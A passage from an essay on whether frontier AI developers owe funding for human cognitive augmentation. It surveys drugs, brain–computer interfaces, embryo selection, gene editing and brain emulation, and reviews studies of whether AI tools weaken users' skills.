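# Whether AI developers are obliged to fund the augmentation of human cognition

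## What would AI developers be asked to fund, and what would it mean to owe it?

Cognitive augmentation is any lasting or on-demand increase in what a person can understand, remember, judge or solve. People have long sought it through schooling and writing, and researchers now also seek it through drugs, genetics, brain implants and software. Some writers want far more money to go into this research, mostly because artificial intelligence is advancing so fast. AI companies have money to spend, but whether the research is worth doing and whether they are morally obliged to fund it are separate questions, and most writing on the subject addresses only the first.

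Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Thinking Machines, Meta and Safe Superintelligence among the major Western ones. He also reproduces a statement in which founders and chief scientists from several of these companies say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. AI that improves AI could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive work.

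Alignment is the task of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend and value. Engineers train modern AI systems on data rather than writing their aims by hand, so a system may behave well in tests and still pursue something its makers never wanted. Some researchers think a misaligned superintelligence would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Much of the recent interest in augmentation comes from the hope that smarter people would have a better chance of solving alignment.

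### Biology, brain interfaces and thinking tools

Biological change includes stimulant drugs, gene editing in the adult brain, and embryo selection, in which parents use genetic scores that predict traits to choose among embryos from in vitro fertilisation. Brain–computer interfaces read signals from the brain, send signals to it, or do both. Some use surgically implanted electrodes, and others use a headset that picks up brain activity from outside the skull. Thinking tools are software, including AI, designed to improve a person's own reasoning instead of replacing it.

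A project can belong to one of these families without augmenting anyone's thinking. Most brain interfaces exist to help patients, for instance by letting a paralysed person steer a wheelchair or a tablet by thought. In *AI as IA*, the philosophers Erler and Müller call some of these devices therapeutic enhancements, because they restore an ordinary ability through an extraordinary one. Such a device is worth having, but steering a tablet by thought does not by itself help the patient understand or solve anything new. A company that paid for it would need a further argument to claim that it had funded cognitive augmentation.

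The size of the improvement also matters. Bostrom and Roache (2009) reported in *Smart Policy* that drugs and other biomedical methods typically raised scores on some laboratory task by 10 to 20 per cent, while memory tricks could raise performance on particular memorisation tasks by more than 1,000 per cent. They did not rank the tricks higher. A trick for memorising one kind of material helps with little else, whereas a small gain in working memory might help with many tasks.

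Advocates of strong augmentation want broad and very large gains. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on alignment research and posts online as TsviBT, set the target in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) at many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above average. On a normal curve, about one person in a trillion reaches that level, so probably nobody alive does. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, TsviBT (2026) defines the goal more loosely as enabling people to be "geniuses or world-class geniuses if they so choose", and concedes that the term is ill-defined. For smaller gains, TsviBT counts a method as genuine if it raises the ability to solve hard problems. This excludes keeping someone awake longer, lifting their mood, or improving scores on tests that do not carry over to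 hard problems.

### Engelbart, and why a chatbot subscription is not enough

The plan to raise human intellect through a deliberate engineering programme goes back to Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, Engelbart (1962) wanted to help people understand complex problems faster and better, and solve some that had defeated them. An edited version published a year later named four means: artifacts, language, methodology and training. Culture has already augmented everyone through these means. Driving through traffic, for example, takes training as well as a good brain. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained human together with the tools, words and methods that person uses.

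Engelbart's main example was an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that could sweep over printed text and copy it into a new draft. He expected it to save labour and, by improving one simple skill, to improve the skills that depend on it. A writer who could easily rearrange drafts could put thoughts down in any order, follow more complicated trails of ideas and then adopt working methods that had been too much trouble.

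On this view, a chatbot could certainly be an augmentation. Bostrom and Roache use almost as broad a definition and rank the web and e-mail among the most powerful cognitive enhancements yet developed. Erler and Müller are stricter. In their example, a calculator gives its user the right answer to a multiplication without improving the user's mathematics, because it replaces the user's reasoning. They therefore reserve "enhancement" for technology that changes how a person functions, and use "intellectual augmentation" for a wider class that also includes mere tools.

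Even on the wide view, selling subscriptions would be an odd way to meet an obligation to fund augmentation, because the customer pays the company. If ordinary sales counted, every developer with a popular product would already have met the obligation, and it would require nothing new. Customers who collect finished answers may also end up no better at thinking, or may lose a skill through lack of practice, which critics call deskilling.

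The line is still hard to draw, because the same model can fall on either side of it. Erler and Müller contrast a proposed "Socratic" moral adviser, an AI that would question its users until they reached sounder opinions of their own, with one that delivers verdicts. They don't condemn all delegation, and see nothing foolish in handing retirement savings to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, and spending the time on something more rewarding. But a person who makes grave moral choices on a machine's advice, and can only repeat the machine's reasons, has arguably failed to develop an important part of themselves.

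According to the extended mind thesis, an outside object can become part of someone's mind if it is reliably available and easy to consult, and if the person accepts what it supplies more or less automatically. If an adviser met these conditions, its reasoning would be the user's own, and the problem would disappear. Erler and Müller note that the thesis is controversial. Even if it is right, it helps little here, because it requires the automatic acceptance that people worried about deskilling want to avoid.

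A workable rule is to ask whether the tool lets people use their own judgement to understand, check or solve things they could not before. Money spent building and testing software for that purpose could count, even if the result looks like a chatbot. TsviBT is open to such projects but would put a "large burden of proof" on them.

### From a research programme to calls for investment

Engelbart already had an argument for funding this work. He thought that if it were left to the market, new equipment would arrive in small steps, each waiting for habits to change. A research effort could go faster by creating demand, because it would show ambitious people what more radical tools would do for them. He appealed to society at large, arguing that the work would "warrant the full-time efforts of an enlightened society", provided its leaders could see a reasonable approach and plausible benefits.

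Bostrom and Roache looked to public funders to support research on cognitive enhancement. They argued that regulators license drugs as treatments for disease, so pharmaceutical firms avoid developing drugs for healthy people, and academics struggle to win grants unless they tie a study to some disorder. They thought one could defend large-scale funding on economic grounds alone, though they called the evidence limited.

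AI then changed the subject of the debate. In 2017, the World Economic Forum's *Forget AI. The real revolution could be IA* presented "intelligence augmentation" as the counterpart of AI, using similar machine learning to assist people instead of replacing them. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, makes a similar idea a design principle. A developer could follow that principle fully in its own products without funding any research on human intelligence. The entrepreneur Jed McCaleb went further in *We have to Upgrade* (2023). He argued that even if AI obeyed people perfectly, it would give awful people far more leverage, so there could be no good outcome unless humans became superintelligent too.

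Philanthropic funding remains small. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-making body, opened a themed round called Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment. TsviBT, one of its advisers, says the planned total is $2–4 million.

### Four strengths of claim

Someone who says that AI developers "should" fund augmentation may mean any of these:

- Funding it is permissible. A developer that pays does nothing wrong.
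- Funding it is praiseworthy but supererogatory: good to do, and not wrong to omit.
- Funding it is an obligation. A developer that could pay and does not acts wrongly.
- Funding it is an obligation that the law should enforce, perhaps through a levy or as a condition of a licence.

Even the weakest of these has opponents when the method is genetic. TsviBT (*New cause area*, 2026) asked effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out where giving does the most good) to put more resources into reproductive genetics. A commenter, huw, replied that reopening any discussion of eugenics is itself harmful. TsviBT rejects the label "eugenics" because the technology would leave choices to parents. Nobody raises that kind of objection to a better note-taking program, so whether augmentation is permissible may depend on the method.

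Evidence of great benefits can show that funding augmentation is praiseworthy rather than merely permissible. It does not by itself show that developers are obliged to fund it, because many beneficial things go unfunded without anyone having done wrong. An obligation also requires a reason why these developers owe this particular good, and moral theory offers several candidates. The obligation might be what philosophers call an imperfect duty, which requires a person to pursue an end but leaves open how, when and how much. A developer could then be obliged to support human thinking without owing money to any particular laboratory. Legal enforcement would require still more, including a definition of augmentation that an inspector could apply, and the trouble with chatbots suggests that such a definition would be hard to write.

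### Who would pay, and in what form

"AI developers" covers at least four possible payers: the company, its charitable foundation if it has one, its founders and its employees. Directors of an ordinary company answer to shareholders for what they give away. OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, so its directors have somewhat more room to give. A foundation must already spend on its charitable purposes, so its trustees would have to decide whether augmentation has a better claim on the money than other causes. Founders and employees would be giving away their own wealth.

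A recent deal involved two of these payers. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was joining the first funding round of a brain-interface laboratory, and listed its own chief executive, Sam Altman, among the laboratory's co-founders "in a personal capacity". Bloomberg put the whole round, which had several investors, at $252 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). If OpenAI were obliged only to see that the research happens, Altman's private support would reduce that obligation, but if the company owed the money because of something it had done, his support would not reduce what it owed.

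The Merge deal also mixes two forms of support. OpenAI took equity and promised to collaborate on scientific AI models, which is help in kind. A developer could also donate computing power. It is awkward to call an equity investment a duty, since the investor hopes to profit. A company may meet an obligation and gain by it, but an investment it would have made anyway is poor evidence that it recognises one. A grant brings no financial return and can leave the researchers independent. OpenAI has used grants for other purposes. In *OpenAI industrial policy for the intelligence age*, it announced a pilot programme of fellowships and research grants to support discussion of its policy ideas. The remaining option is in-house research, which would use the developer's own engineers and leave it in control of the results.

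### Who has said that developers owe it

Few writers state the obligation explicitly. The clearest statement comes from David Stephen, who writes on what he calls conceptual brain science. In *Who Will Incorporate A Lab for Human Intelligence Research, Amid AI?*, he complains that no AI company has a laboratory devoted to explaining how human intelligence works, and that none has adopted a rule that some fraction of AI investment "must go to" the subject. In another article, he proposes judging whether a company is on humanity's side by what it is doing to improve human intelligence without AI.

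These are opinion pieces, and they leave out most of the detail and argument. Stephen names no fraction. He hints that the duty arises because AI companies are weakening human intelligence, but he does not develop this into an argument. His demand is narrower than cognitive augmentation in general. He dismisses neurotechnology as external to the person, so the Merge investment would probably not satisfy him. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he has pitched venture capitalists a laboratory of this kind, based on his own theory of electrical and chemical signals, with a promise of returns within a quarter.

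Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much better known, and they stop short of the claim. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for halting the race to superintelligence. In an online supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they call human intelligence enhancement an option that "deserves a lot more investment and exploration", and they write elsewhere in it that "humanity should be augmenting humans". In a standing appeal for collaborators, they invite funders, investors, scientists, policymakers and skilled generalists to get in touch, but they don't say there that AI companies, which they want shut down, owe any funding. Their argument would be an odd basis for a duty on OpenAI to sponsor augmentation while it continues developing AI, because they say the plan cannot run alongside AI development.

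TsviBT likewise appeals to effective altruists and, in the 2024 *Overview*, to anyone with a great deal of money. The founder of a frontier AI developer may well be that rich, but so are people who have nothing to do with AI.

*Cognitive assets and defensive acceleration* makes a related proposal directly to developers. It says they should pledge a "non-trivial fraction" of their cognitive assets, roughly the thinking power their AI gives them, to protecting humanity from existential threats, through work such as alignment research and the design of governance. Someone could adapt the proposal to augmentation by arguing that better human thinking is itself a defence. But it applies only to developers who want to show credibly that they are responsible stewards of powerful technology, and a company with no such wish could ignore it without contradicting itself.

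## Which methods of raising human cognitive ability could money speed up?

Funding augmentation would achieve little if no method could improve people's thinking with more money. The methods that work on adults today have small effects. The more ambitious ones either have no evidence from humans or start with an embryo, and the child then needs about twenty years to grow up. AI-based thinking tools could reach people much sooner, but they may also weaken their users' skills.

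### Stimulant drugs and brain stimulation

Stimulants such as methylphenidate and amphetamine increase the dopamine and noradrenaline available between neurons, which helps a person stay alert and persist with a task. They act within an hour or two and wear off within a day. Bostrom and Roache reported gains of 10 to 20 per cent on laboratory tasks, but those figures are optimistic. Trials on healthy, rested adults have mostly found small benefits, and some have found none. A drug that keeps a tired engineer working may be useful, but it fails TsviBT's test for genuine augmentation, which is whether the person can solve harder problems.

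Researchers can also stimulate the brain through the skull, using weak electric currents or magnetic pulses that change how readily the neurons underneath fire. Any effect appears within hours or, after repeated sessions, within weeks. Results vary considerably between laboratories. TsviBT suspects that magnetic stimulation might free people from inhibitions without improving their best thinking, but is willing to consider evidence to the contrary.

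Algernon's law, as TsviBT calls it, is an evolutionary reason to expect little from simple methods. If a small change to the brain made people cleverer without any drawback, it would probably have evolved already, so any easy improvement is likely to have one. The rule has exceptions. The brain evolved under limits on energy, for example, and people with plenty of food might gladly accept one that burned more. Everyone also carries slightly harmful mutations that natural selection has not removed, and genetic methods try to take advantage of this.

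Money could pay for larger trials of drugs and brain stimulation, but larger trials wouldn't make a weak effect stronger. Funding better measurement may be more useful. TsviBT wants tests that can detect a real increase in intelligence, and every other method for adults would need them too.

### Brain–computer interfaces

An implanted interface records the electrical activity of neurons near its electrodes. Software learns which patterns accompany an intended movement or word, then moves a cursor or produces speech. Paralysed patients have typed and spoken with these interfaces, which is good evidence that they can restore lost function, though it comes from few people. *The pieces are finally in place* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Will Biederman, who developed the chip in the first implants from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, puts the total at "only around one hundred people". Biederman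 has an interest in how implants compare with other devices, because his new company, Bridge Neurotech, is building one that needs no implant.

Bridge's device uses functional ultrasound, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, and AI models decode the signal. In October 2026 the company was enrolling healthy adults in California for its first human study, along with people who have had part of their skull replaced with certain synthetic materials. Participants do simple tasks while the device measures their brain activity. The study tests whether the device can read brain activity and isn't meant to improve participants' thinking. Merge Labs, which OpenAI invested in, is also developing an ultrasound interface. Blood flow lags behind the firing of neurons by a second or more, which limits how fast such a device could read thoughts, however good the decoding is.

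No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that a brain interface improved a healthy person's reasoning. This is only weak evidence that interfaces can't do so, because hardly anyone has tried. A commenter on TsviBT's 2024 overview, who had researched human intelligence amplification for a few years before turning to AI alignment, pointed out that human experiments have concentrated on the brain areas that handle sensation and movement. These areas are the best understood and the least relevant to intelligence.

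More fundamentally, a faster link between the brain and a computer might not help at all. A mathematician may read a page of proof in a minute but need a week to understand it, and sending the page straight into the brain would shorten only the reading. To speed up the understanding, the computer would have to improve the brain's own activity, and TsviBT objects that nobody knows how to write a program that does this.

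Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, models a similar idea mathematically. Let Φ be the brain's processing capacity and I the information that must pass between brain and machine. The brain has to handle everything that passes, so I cannot exceed Φ. The amount the person can process personally increases with both quantities, so it peaks when I equals Φ, however powerful the machine is. Kitamura applies this limit only to consent, assuming that a decision is a person's own only if that person's brain made it. The model sets no limit on the combined capacity of brain and machine. The limit on personal processing follows from the model's assumptions and isn't based on data, but it would apply equally to anyone who had to understand an AI's argument instead of just receiving its conclusion.

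Some designs avoid the problem by connecting neurons to other neurons. White matter, the brain's long-range wiring, makes up about half of a human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. TsviBT infers that humans evolved so many long-range connections, despite their heavy demands on the body, because they matter for intelligence, and that artificial connections between distant regions might therefore help. The regions would adapt to use the new connections, so nobody would have to write the program. TsviBT guesses that a major effect would need more than a million connections. Current implants provide fewer than ten thousand, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record.

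Money could go into gentler electrodes with many more contacts. The US National Science Foundation is already giving $15 million to a Princeton-led project on brain-computer interfaces, according to Princeton Engineering's *Initiative to develop brain-computer interfaces receives $15 million in federal funding* (2026). But TsviBT, who thinks Neuralink is making good commercial progress, doesn't know how to speed up the hardware. Research into which connections, if any, would make a healthy person reason better costs less and looks neglected. Without it, a developer could spend twenty years funding excellent medical devices that don't augment anyone's cognition.

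### Embryo selection, and what the arithmetic allows

In embryo selection, a clinic takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A company then calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents use the scores to choose among the embryos, which are unaltered, so they might have had the same child without selection.

The expected gain in IQ points, compared with picking an embryo at random, is:

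E × 15 × √(s ÷ 2)

Here s is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. s is divided by two because siblings show only about half the genetic variation of the whole population. E is how far, on average, the highest of several random draws from a normal curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations. For ten draws it is 1.54. With ten embryos and a score that explains 10 per cent of the variation, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 points.

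Earlier scores were much weaker. In *Embryo selection*, Gwern calculated that the best score of 2016 would give about 3 points from ten embryos, and put the ceiling for methods based on common variants at about 9 points.

The highest recent figure comes from Nucleus Genomics, a company that sells embryo scores to parents. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the model Nucleus presented in September 2026 explains about 19 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability within families. Applying the formula gives 1.54 × 15 × √0.095, or about 7.1 points, close to Nucleus's own estimate of 7.2. The company also gives a figure of 14.3 points, but that is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos, which parents would gain only if they would otherwise have chosen the worst.

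The phrase "within families" matters because a score can predict well across a population partly by picking up family circumstances that go along with certain genes. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same family, so that part of the prediction is useless for choosing among them. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* therefore recommends checking scores on pairs of siblings to see how much predictive power remains. The problem is worst for cognitive ability because researchers have found between-family effects most often in the cognitive domain, according to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence*.

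The geneticist Sasha Gusev, a prominent sceptic, writes in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that the published score explains 4.9 per cent of the variation in IQ, which implies a gain of under 4 points from choosing among ten embryos. Based on a large study of siblings, he estimates that no score of this type could explain more than 14 per cent, which would raise the gain to about 6 points. For comparison, when someone takes an IQ test twice within a month, the two results differ by 8 points on average.

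Nucleus's 19 per cent is above Gusev's supposed maximum of 14 per cent, but test noise may explain the difference. UK Biobank, the research database behind much of this work, measures reasoning with 13 questions that take a few minutes. A test that short measures ability badly, so even a perfect genetic predictor would match its results only loosely. Researchers can correct for this by estimating how much the same people's results vary between sittings. If Gusev's figure came from tests about as noisy as UK Biobank's, the correction would raise it to roughly 23 per cent, which is above Nucleus's figure. The correction is reasonable because parents care about ability rather than results on a short quiz, but the corrected figure depends on how well researchers have estimated the noise.

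Even if 19 per cent is right, most parents would gain less than 7 points:

- Many couples do not have ten healthy embryos. Gusev calls that number "already quite optimistic". With five, the expected gain is 5.4 points, and with three it is 3.9.
- The chosen embryo may not become a baby. If each transfer had an even chance of success and the parents worked down the ranking, the expected gain from ten embryos would fall from 7.1 to about 5.2 points.
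- Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. Scores built on European data typically lose a third or more of their predictive strength in people of African or East Asian ancestry.
- Parents who also want to avoid heart disease or schizophrenia cannot always take the embryo with the highest cognitive score.
- People tend to marry people like themselves. Depending on why they do, this can make a couple's embryos more alike genetically and leave less to choose from.

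Nobody has measured the gain in children; Nucleus's figures come from modelling. Individual results would also depend heavily on chance. If a score explains 19 per cent of the differences between siblings, the higher-scoring of two embryos would grow into the more intelligent adult only about 64 per cent of the time. In September 2026 the US National Advertising Division, an advertising watchdog, understandably concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus disagrees and will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026).

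The American Society for Reproductive Medicine also objects that polygenic screening lacks the evidence of efficacy and safety that a clinical service needs, Radar Digital reports. Porneso (2026) observes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that scientists are divided. Part of the difficulty is that they have no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before parents use it (Live Science, 2026). The sceptics cited do not show that the gain is zero, and the arithmetic suggests that it is probably a few points.

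Money could raise that number in two ways. One is to improve the scores through larger genetic studies with longer cognitive tests, and to collect more sibling data to show which improvements are real. Expanding one study from about 270,000 people to more than 430,000 recently raised the number of common variants linked to cognitive ability from 385 to 608. The other is to supply more embryos. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, a promotional industry article, points to in vitro gametogenesis, which would make eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells. But under the formula, extra embryos add little. With the 19 per cent score, going from ten embryos to twenty adds only 1.5 points, and a thousand embryos would yield a total gain of about 15.

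### Editing the germline, and selecting without births

Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or early embryo, so every cell of the resulting person carries the change and their children can inherit it. The older CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA, and human embryos usually repair such cuts badly. When the Columbia University geneticist Dieter Egli and his team tried CRISPR on embryos, it mostly failed and deleted large sections of chromosomes or whole ones, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026).

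Base editing is gentler. A base editor makes a tiny nick in one strand of DNA and then guides the cell to change the targeted letter (Zimmer, 2026). In June 2026 Egli's team reported using it on human embryos to alter PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and a pair of genes involved in making haemoglobin. *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely* (Palmgren, 2026) reports that the editing was efficient and caused no detectable large deletions at the target sites. However, some embryos were mosaics, meaning that their cells did not all carry the same edits, and the editors also changed DNA in unintended places.

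Egli's team was not trying to develop a treatment, let alone raise intelligence, and no one carried the embryos to term. The preprint ends with a warning that the work is far from clinical use, as the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) notes. But Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, who helped develop gene editing, called it a "gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements", according to Tangermann (2026). Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* also quotes Komor as saying "the cat's out of the bag". Nucleus, a company that sells IQ predictions, supported the research and so already has a stake in embryo editing.

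Raising intelligence this way would be much harder. Egli's team edited two sites, while thousands of variants affect cognitive ability, each by a tiny amount. Editing also requires knowing which variants cause the effect. A polygenic score can rank embryos using harmless markers that usually sit close to those variants, but editing the markers would do nothing. Even with the right variants identified, an editor would have to make hundreds of changes without damaging the embryo.

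TsviBT therefore considers methods that repeat selection in the laboratory more promising. When the body makes eggs or sperm, each cell shuffles its two sets of chromosomes and passes on one set. If researchers could make cultured cells do this, they could keep the cells with the best scores, combine them and repeat the process, completing many generations of selection in a few months. TsviBT assumes a genome whose score is ten standard deviations above average. A score that explains one ninth of the variation in IQ has a correlation of one third with it, and one standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so the expected gain is 10 × 1/3 × 15, or 50 points.

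That would be an enormous change, although 50 points is less than half of TsviBT's own target of seven standard deviations. The calculation also assumes that small genetic effects keep adding up linearly far beyond any genome that has ever existed. Gusev's essay gives a reason for caution even within the ordinary range. In UK Biobank, genetic variants' direct effects on people's own cognitive ability had a correlation of −0.59 with the apparent effects of the same variants when they were in the parents. Gusev thinks the studies probably contain confounding that nobody understands yet, and doesn't conclude that genes really work in opposite directions in parents and children. Such an error does little harm when parents choose among ten embryos, but ten standard deviations of selection would magnify it.

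According to TsviBT, the main bottleneck is epigenetic. Chemical marks on DNA control which genes are active, and eggs and sperm carry special patterns of these marks that a healthy embryo needs. Cells grown and selected in a dish would have the wrong marks, and researchers don't fully understand the right ones or how to restore them. This is a fairly well-defined problem in basic biology, so it is a plausible use for a large grant. The work would also interest people who study infertility and early development. But even if the research succeeded, the resulting children would need about twenty years to grow up.

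### Gene editing and new tissue in the adult brain

Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. The idea is to send gene editors into the brain to give living neurons some of the variants linked to higher intelligence. Zimmer mentions that in 2025 doctors used custom-made base editors to cure a baby of a potentially lethal genetic disorder. But those editors went to the liver, which readily takes up such molecules from the blood. A barrier keeps most of them out of the brain, where an editor would have to reach a large share of the neurons.

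Delivery is the bottleneck that TsviBT would most like someone to solve. It matters for many brain diseases too, so funding it would have value even if it never raised anyone's intelligence. Its effect on intelligence is much less clear, because many of the relevant variants act while the brain is growing, and those genes may no longer be active in an adult. TsviBT guesses at an optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations, doubts that the effect would be large, and would welcome research to estimate it. Animal experiments could begin that research before delivery is perfected.

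Surgeons might instead add neurons. Researchers have transplanted organoids, small clumps of lab-grown human brain tissue, into rodents, where they connected to the animals' neural circuits. In Kitamura's model, the limit on interfaces doesn't apply to this tissue because it counts as part of the brain that does the understanding. But Kitamura also assumes that adding more tissue increases the risk to the person's sense of identity. The commenter who defended interfaces against TsviBT was more pessimistic about transplants, arguing that it is hard to wire neurons correctly into an adult brain and that badly connected neurons may do more harm than having too few.

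TsviBT also lists ways of making adult brain cells behave more like a child's, such as loosening the molecular nets that surround some neurons and help fix their connections in place. A brain that learned like a child's might forget things it had already learned, and TsviBT thinks large changes would carry a huge risk of mental illness.

Advocates of augmentation can cite little work on enhancing adults. The reading list that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has seven entries on germline methods and two on adult enhancement, one of which it describes as speculations. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book, say they are not experts in the relevant biotechnology.

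### Brain emulation

Brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. The simulated mind could run faster, run as many copies at once, or try changes to itself and undo the bad ones. There is no evidence from humans that this would work. Researchers have mapped the wiring of a whole fruit fly brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has about 86 billion. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what neurons do. TsviBT notes that scientists partly understand the processes in a neuron that take less than a second, but understand very little about the slower ones that thinking and learning depend on.

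Money could buy faster scanning and more research on those slow processes. TsviBT would not want to fund emulation, mainly because of the danger. A partly successful project might teach AI developers how to build more powerful AI before it produced a faithful copy of anyone, and an inaccurate copy could have distorted values. It is also doubtful whether emulation would augment an existing person. A person who was scanned would still have the same brain, while a faster version of them ran on a computer.

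### Why Benson-Tilsen favours reproductive genetics

TsviBT's 2024 overview compares all these approaches in what it accurately calls a "table of made-up numbers". When a reader complained about the numbers, TsviBT replied that they were predictions about a huge variety of complicated things, and that only some had received hard thought. Another reader defended them as a way of stating intuitions so that people can argue with them. I think that is fair as long as nobody later quotes the numbers as estimates from data, but the reasoning behind the ranking is more useful than the numbers.

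TsviBT dismisses drugs, brain training, sleep and note-taking software as "weaksauce" because none of them would produce a genius. Among the approaches that might, TsviBT distinguishes engineering the brain from copying nature. Engineering the brain requires knowing what limits human thinking and how to relieve those limits, and nobody knows this. Genetics doesn't require that knowledge. Billions of people already differ in intelligence, partly for genetic reasons, and statisticians can identify which variants are associated with higher ability without knowing how any of them works. TsviBT adds that the same technology could reduce the risk of disease, which is a separate reason to develop it.

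In the same post, TsviBT acknowledges two disadvantages of reproductive genetics. It can only benefit future children, and it is harder to improve by trial and error because each trial is a person. TsviBT would like a faster method but doesn't see one that is likely to work.

This ranking depends on wanting world-class geniuses, so a donor with a different goal could accept the reasoning and still choose differently. Someone who would be satisfied with a small, reliable improvement in many working adults might prefer to fund better trials and tests, while someone who cared mostly about patients would fund interfaces. The delays in the table below are rough judgements, counted from today. Whether they are too long depends on how quickly AI advances.

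| Method | Best human evidence | Bottleneck that money could relieve | Delay before an adult thinks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulant drugs | Small, temporary gains on some tasks | Large trials; tests of real problem-solving | Hours, for a small effect |
| Brain stimulation | Mixed results on laboratory tasks | Large trials; tests of real problem-solving | Hours to weeks, if it works |
| Implanted interfaces | Restored communication and control in patients; no shown gain in healthy reasoning | More connections with less damage; knowing what to connect | Unknown |
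| Ultrasound interfaces | Early studies that measure brain activity | Signal quality; knowing how to turn a reading into better thought | Unknown |
| Embryo selection | Scores predict some sibling differences; no measured gain in selected children | Larger sibling studies; longer cognitive tests; more embryos | About 20 years |
| Germline editing | Edits at two sites in embryos that nobody carried to term | Causal variants; mosaicism; unwanted edits | Research time plus about 20 years |
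| Repeated selection in cultured cells | None | Restoring the epigenetic marks that embryos need | Research time plus about 20 years |
| Gene editing in adult brains | None for intelligence | Delivery to neurons; estimates of the adult effect | Unknown; perhaps months after a working treatment |
| Added brain tissue | None for intelligence | Growing good neurons and connecting them correctly | Unknown |
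| Brain emulation | None | Scanning; understanding slow processes in neurons | Unknown, and the original person may not benefit |

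## Do AI tools strengthen or weaken their users' thinking?

AI tools are the only kind of cognitive augmentation that frontier developers already provide. If these tools often weaken their users' skills, there is harm for developers to repair, in addition to any benefits they could offer.

An AI tool can change the quality of someone's results, what they can do without the tool, and how well they notice its mistakes. These can change independently. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes the immediate output, Y, from ΔK, the change in a person's unaided ability over a period of using the tool. AI companies' usage records capture Y at best. Measuring ΔK requires testing people without the tool before and after that period. Measuring whether they know when to trust the tool requires a different test, in which the tool is sometimes wrong.

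### Better practice, worse exams

A school trial shows how performance with AI can rise while unaided ability falls. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school. Over four 90-minute sessions covering about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics, one group practised with textbooks and notes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. A second group used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. A third used GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. All pupils then sat an exam without AI.

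Pupils with GPT Base did 48 per cent better than the textbook group in practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam. Bastani and colleagues concluded that these pupils had used the chatbot as a "crutch". Pupils with GPT Tutor did 127 per cent better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably different from the textbook group's. A layer of instructions, which any developer could add, therefore removed most of the harm but produced no detectable benefit in the exam. A company that looked only at practice scores would have wrongly concluded that the tutor greatly improved learning.

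Experienced adults can lose out in the same way when they are learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study connected with Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be chance.

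The gap was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. Losing debugging skills is a problem because people need them to check AI-written code.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after about ten minutes of solving fraction problems with AI. Participants solved twelve problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar, then three more with no help. On those three, the people who had lost the AI solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. The comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and the AI could help weak participants meet that threshold.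 When they repeated the experiment with a pretest and 585 people, the gap in problems solved shrank to 71 per cent against 77, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

The smaller gap is more credible, but even that may partly reflect boredom. Participants earned the same whether or not they got the answers right, and someone who has just had a machine do their fractions may not want to go back to doing them by hand.

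### Tutors that teach

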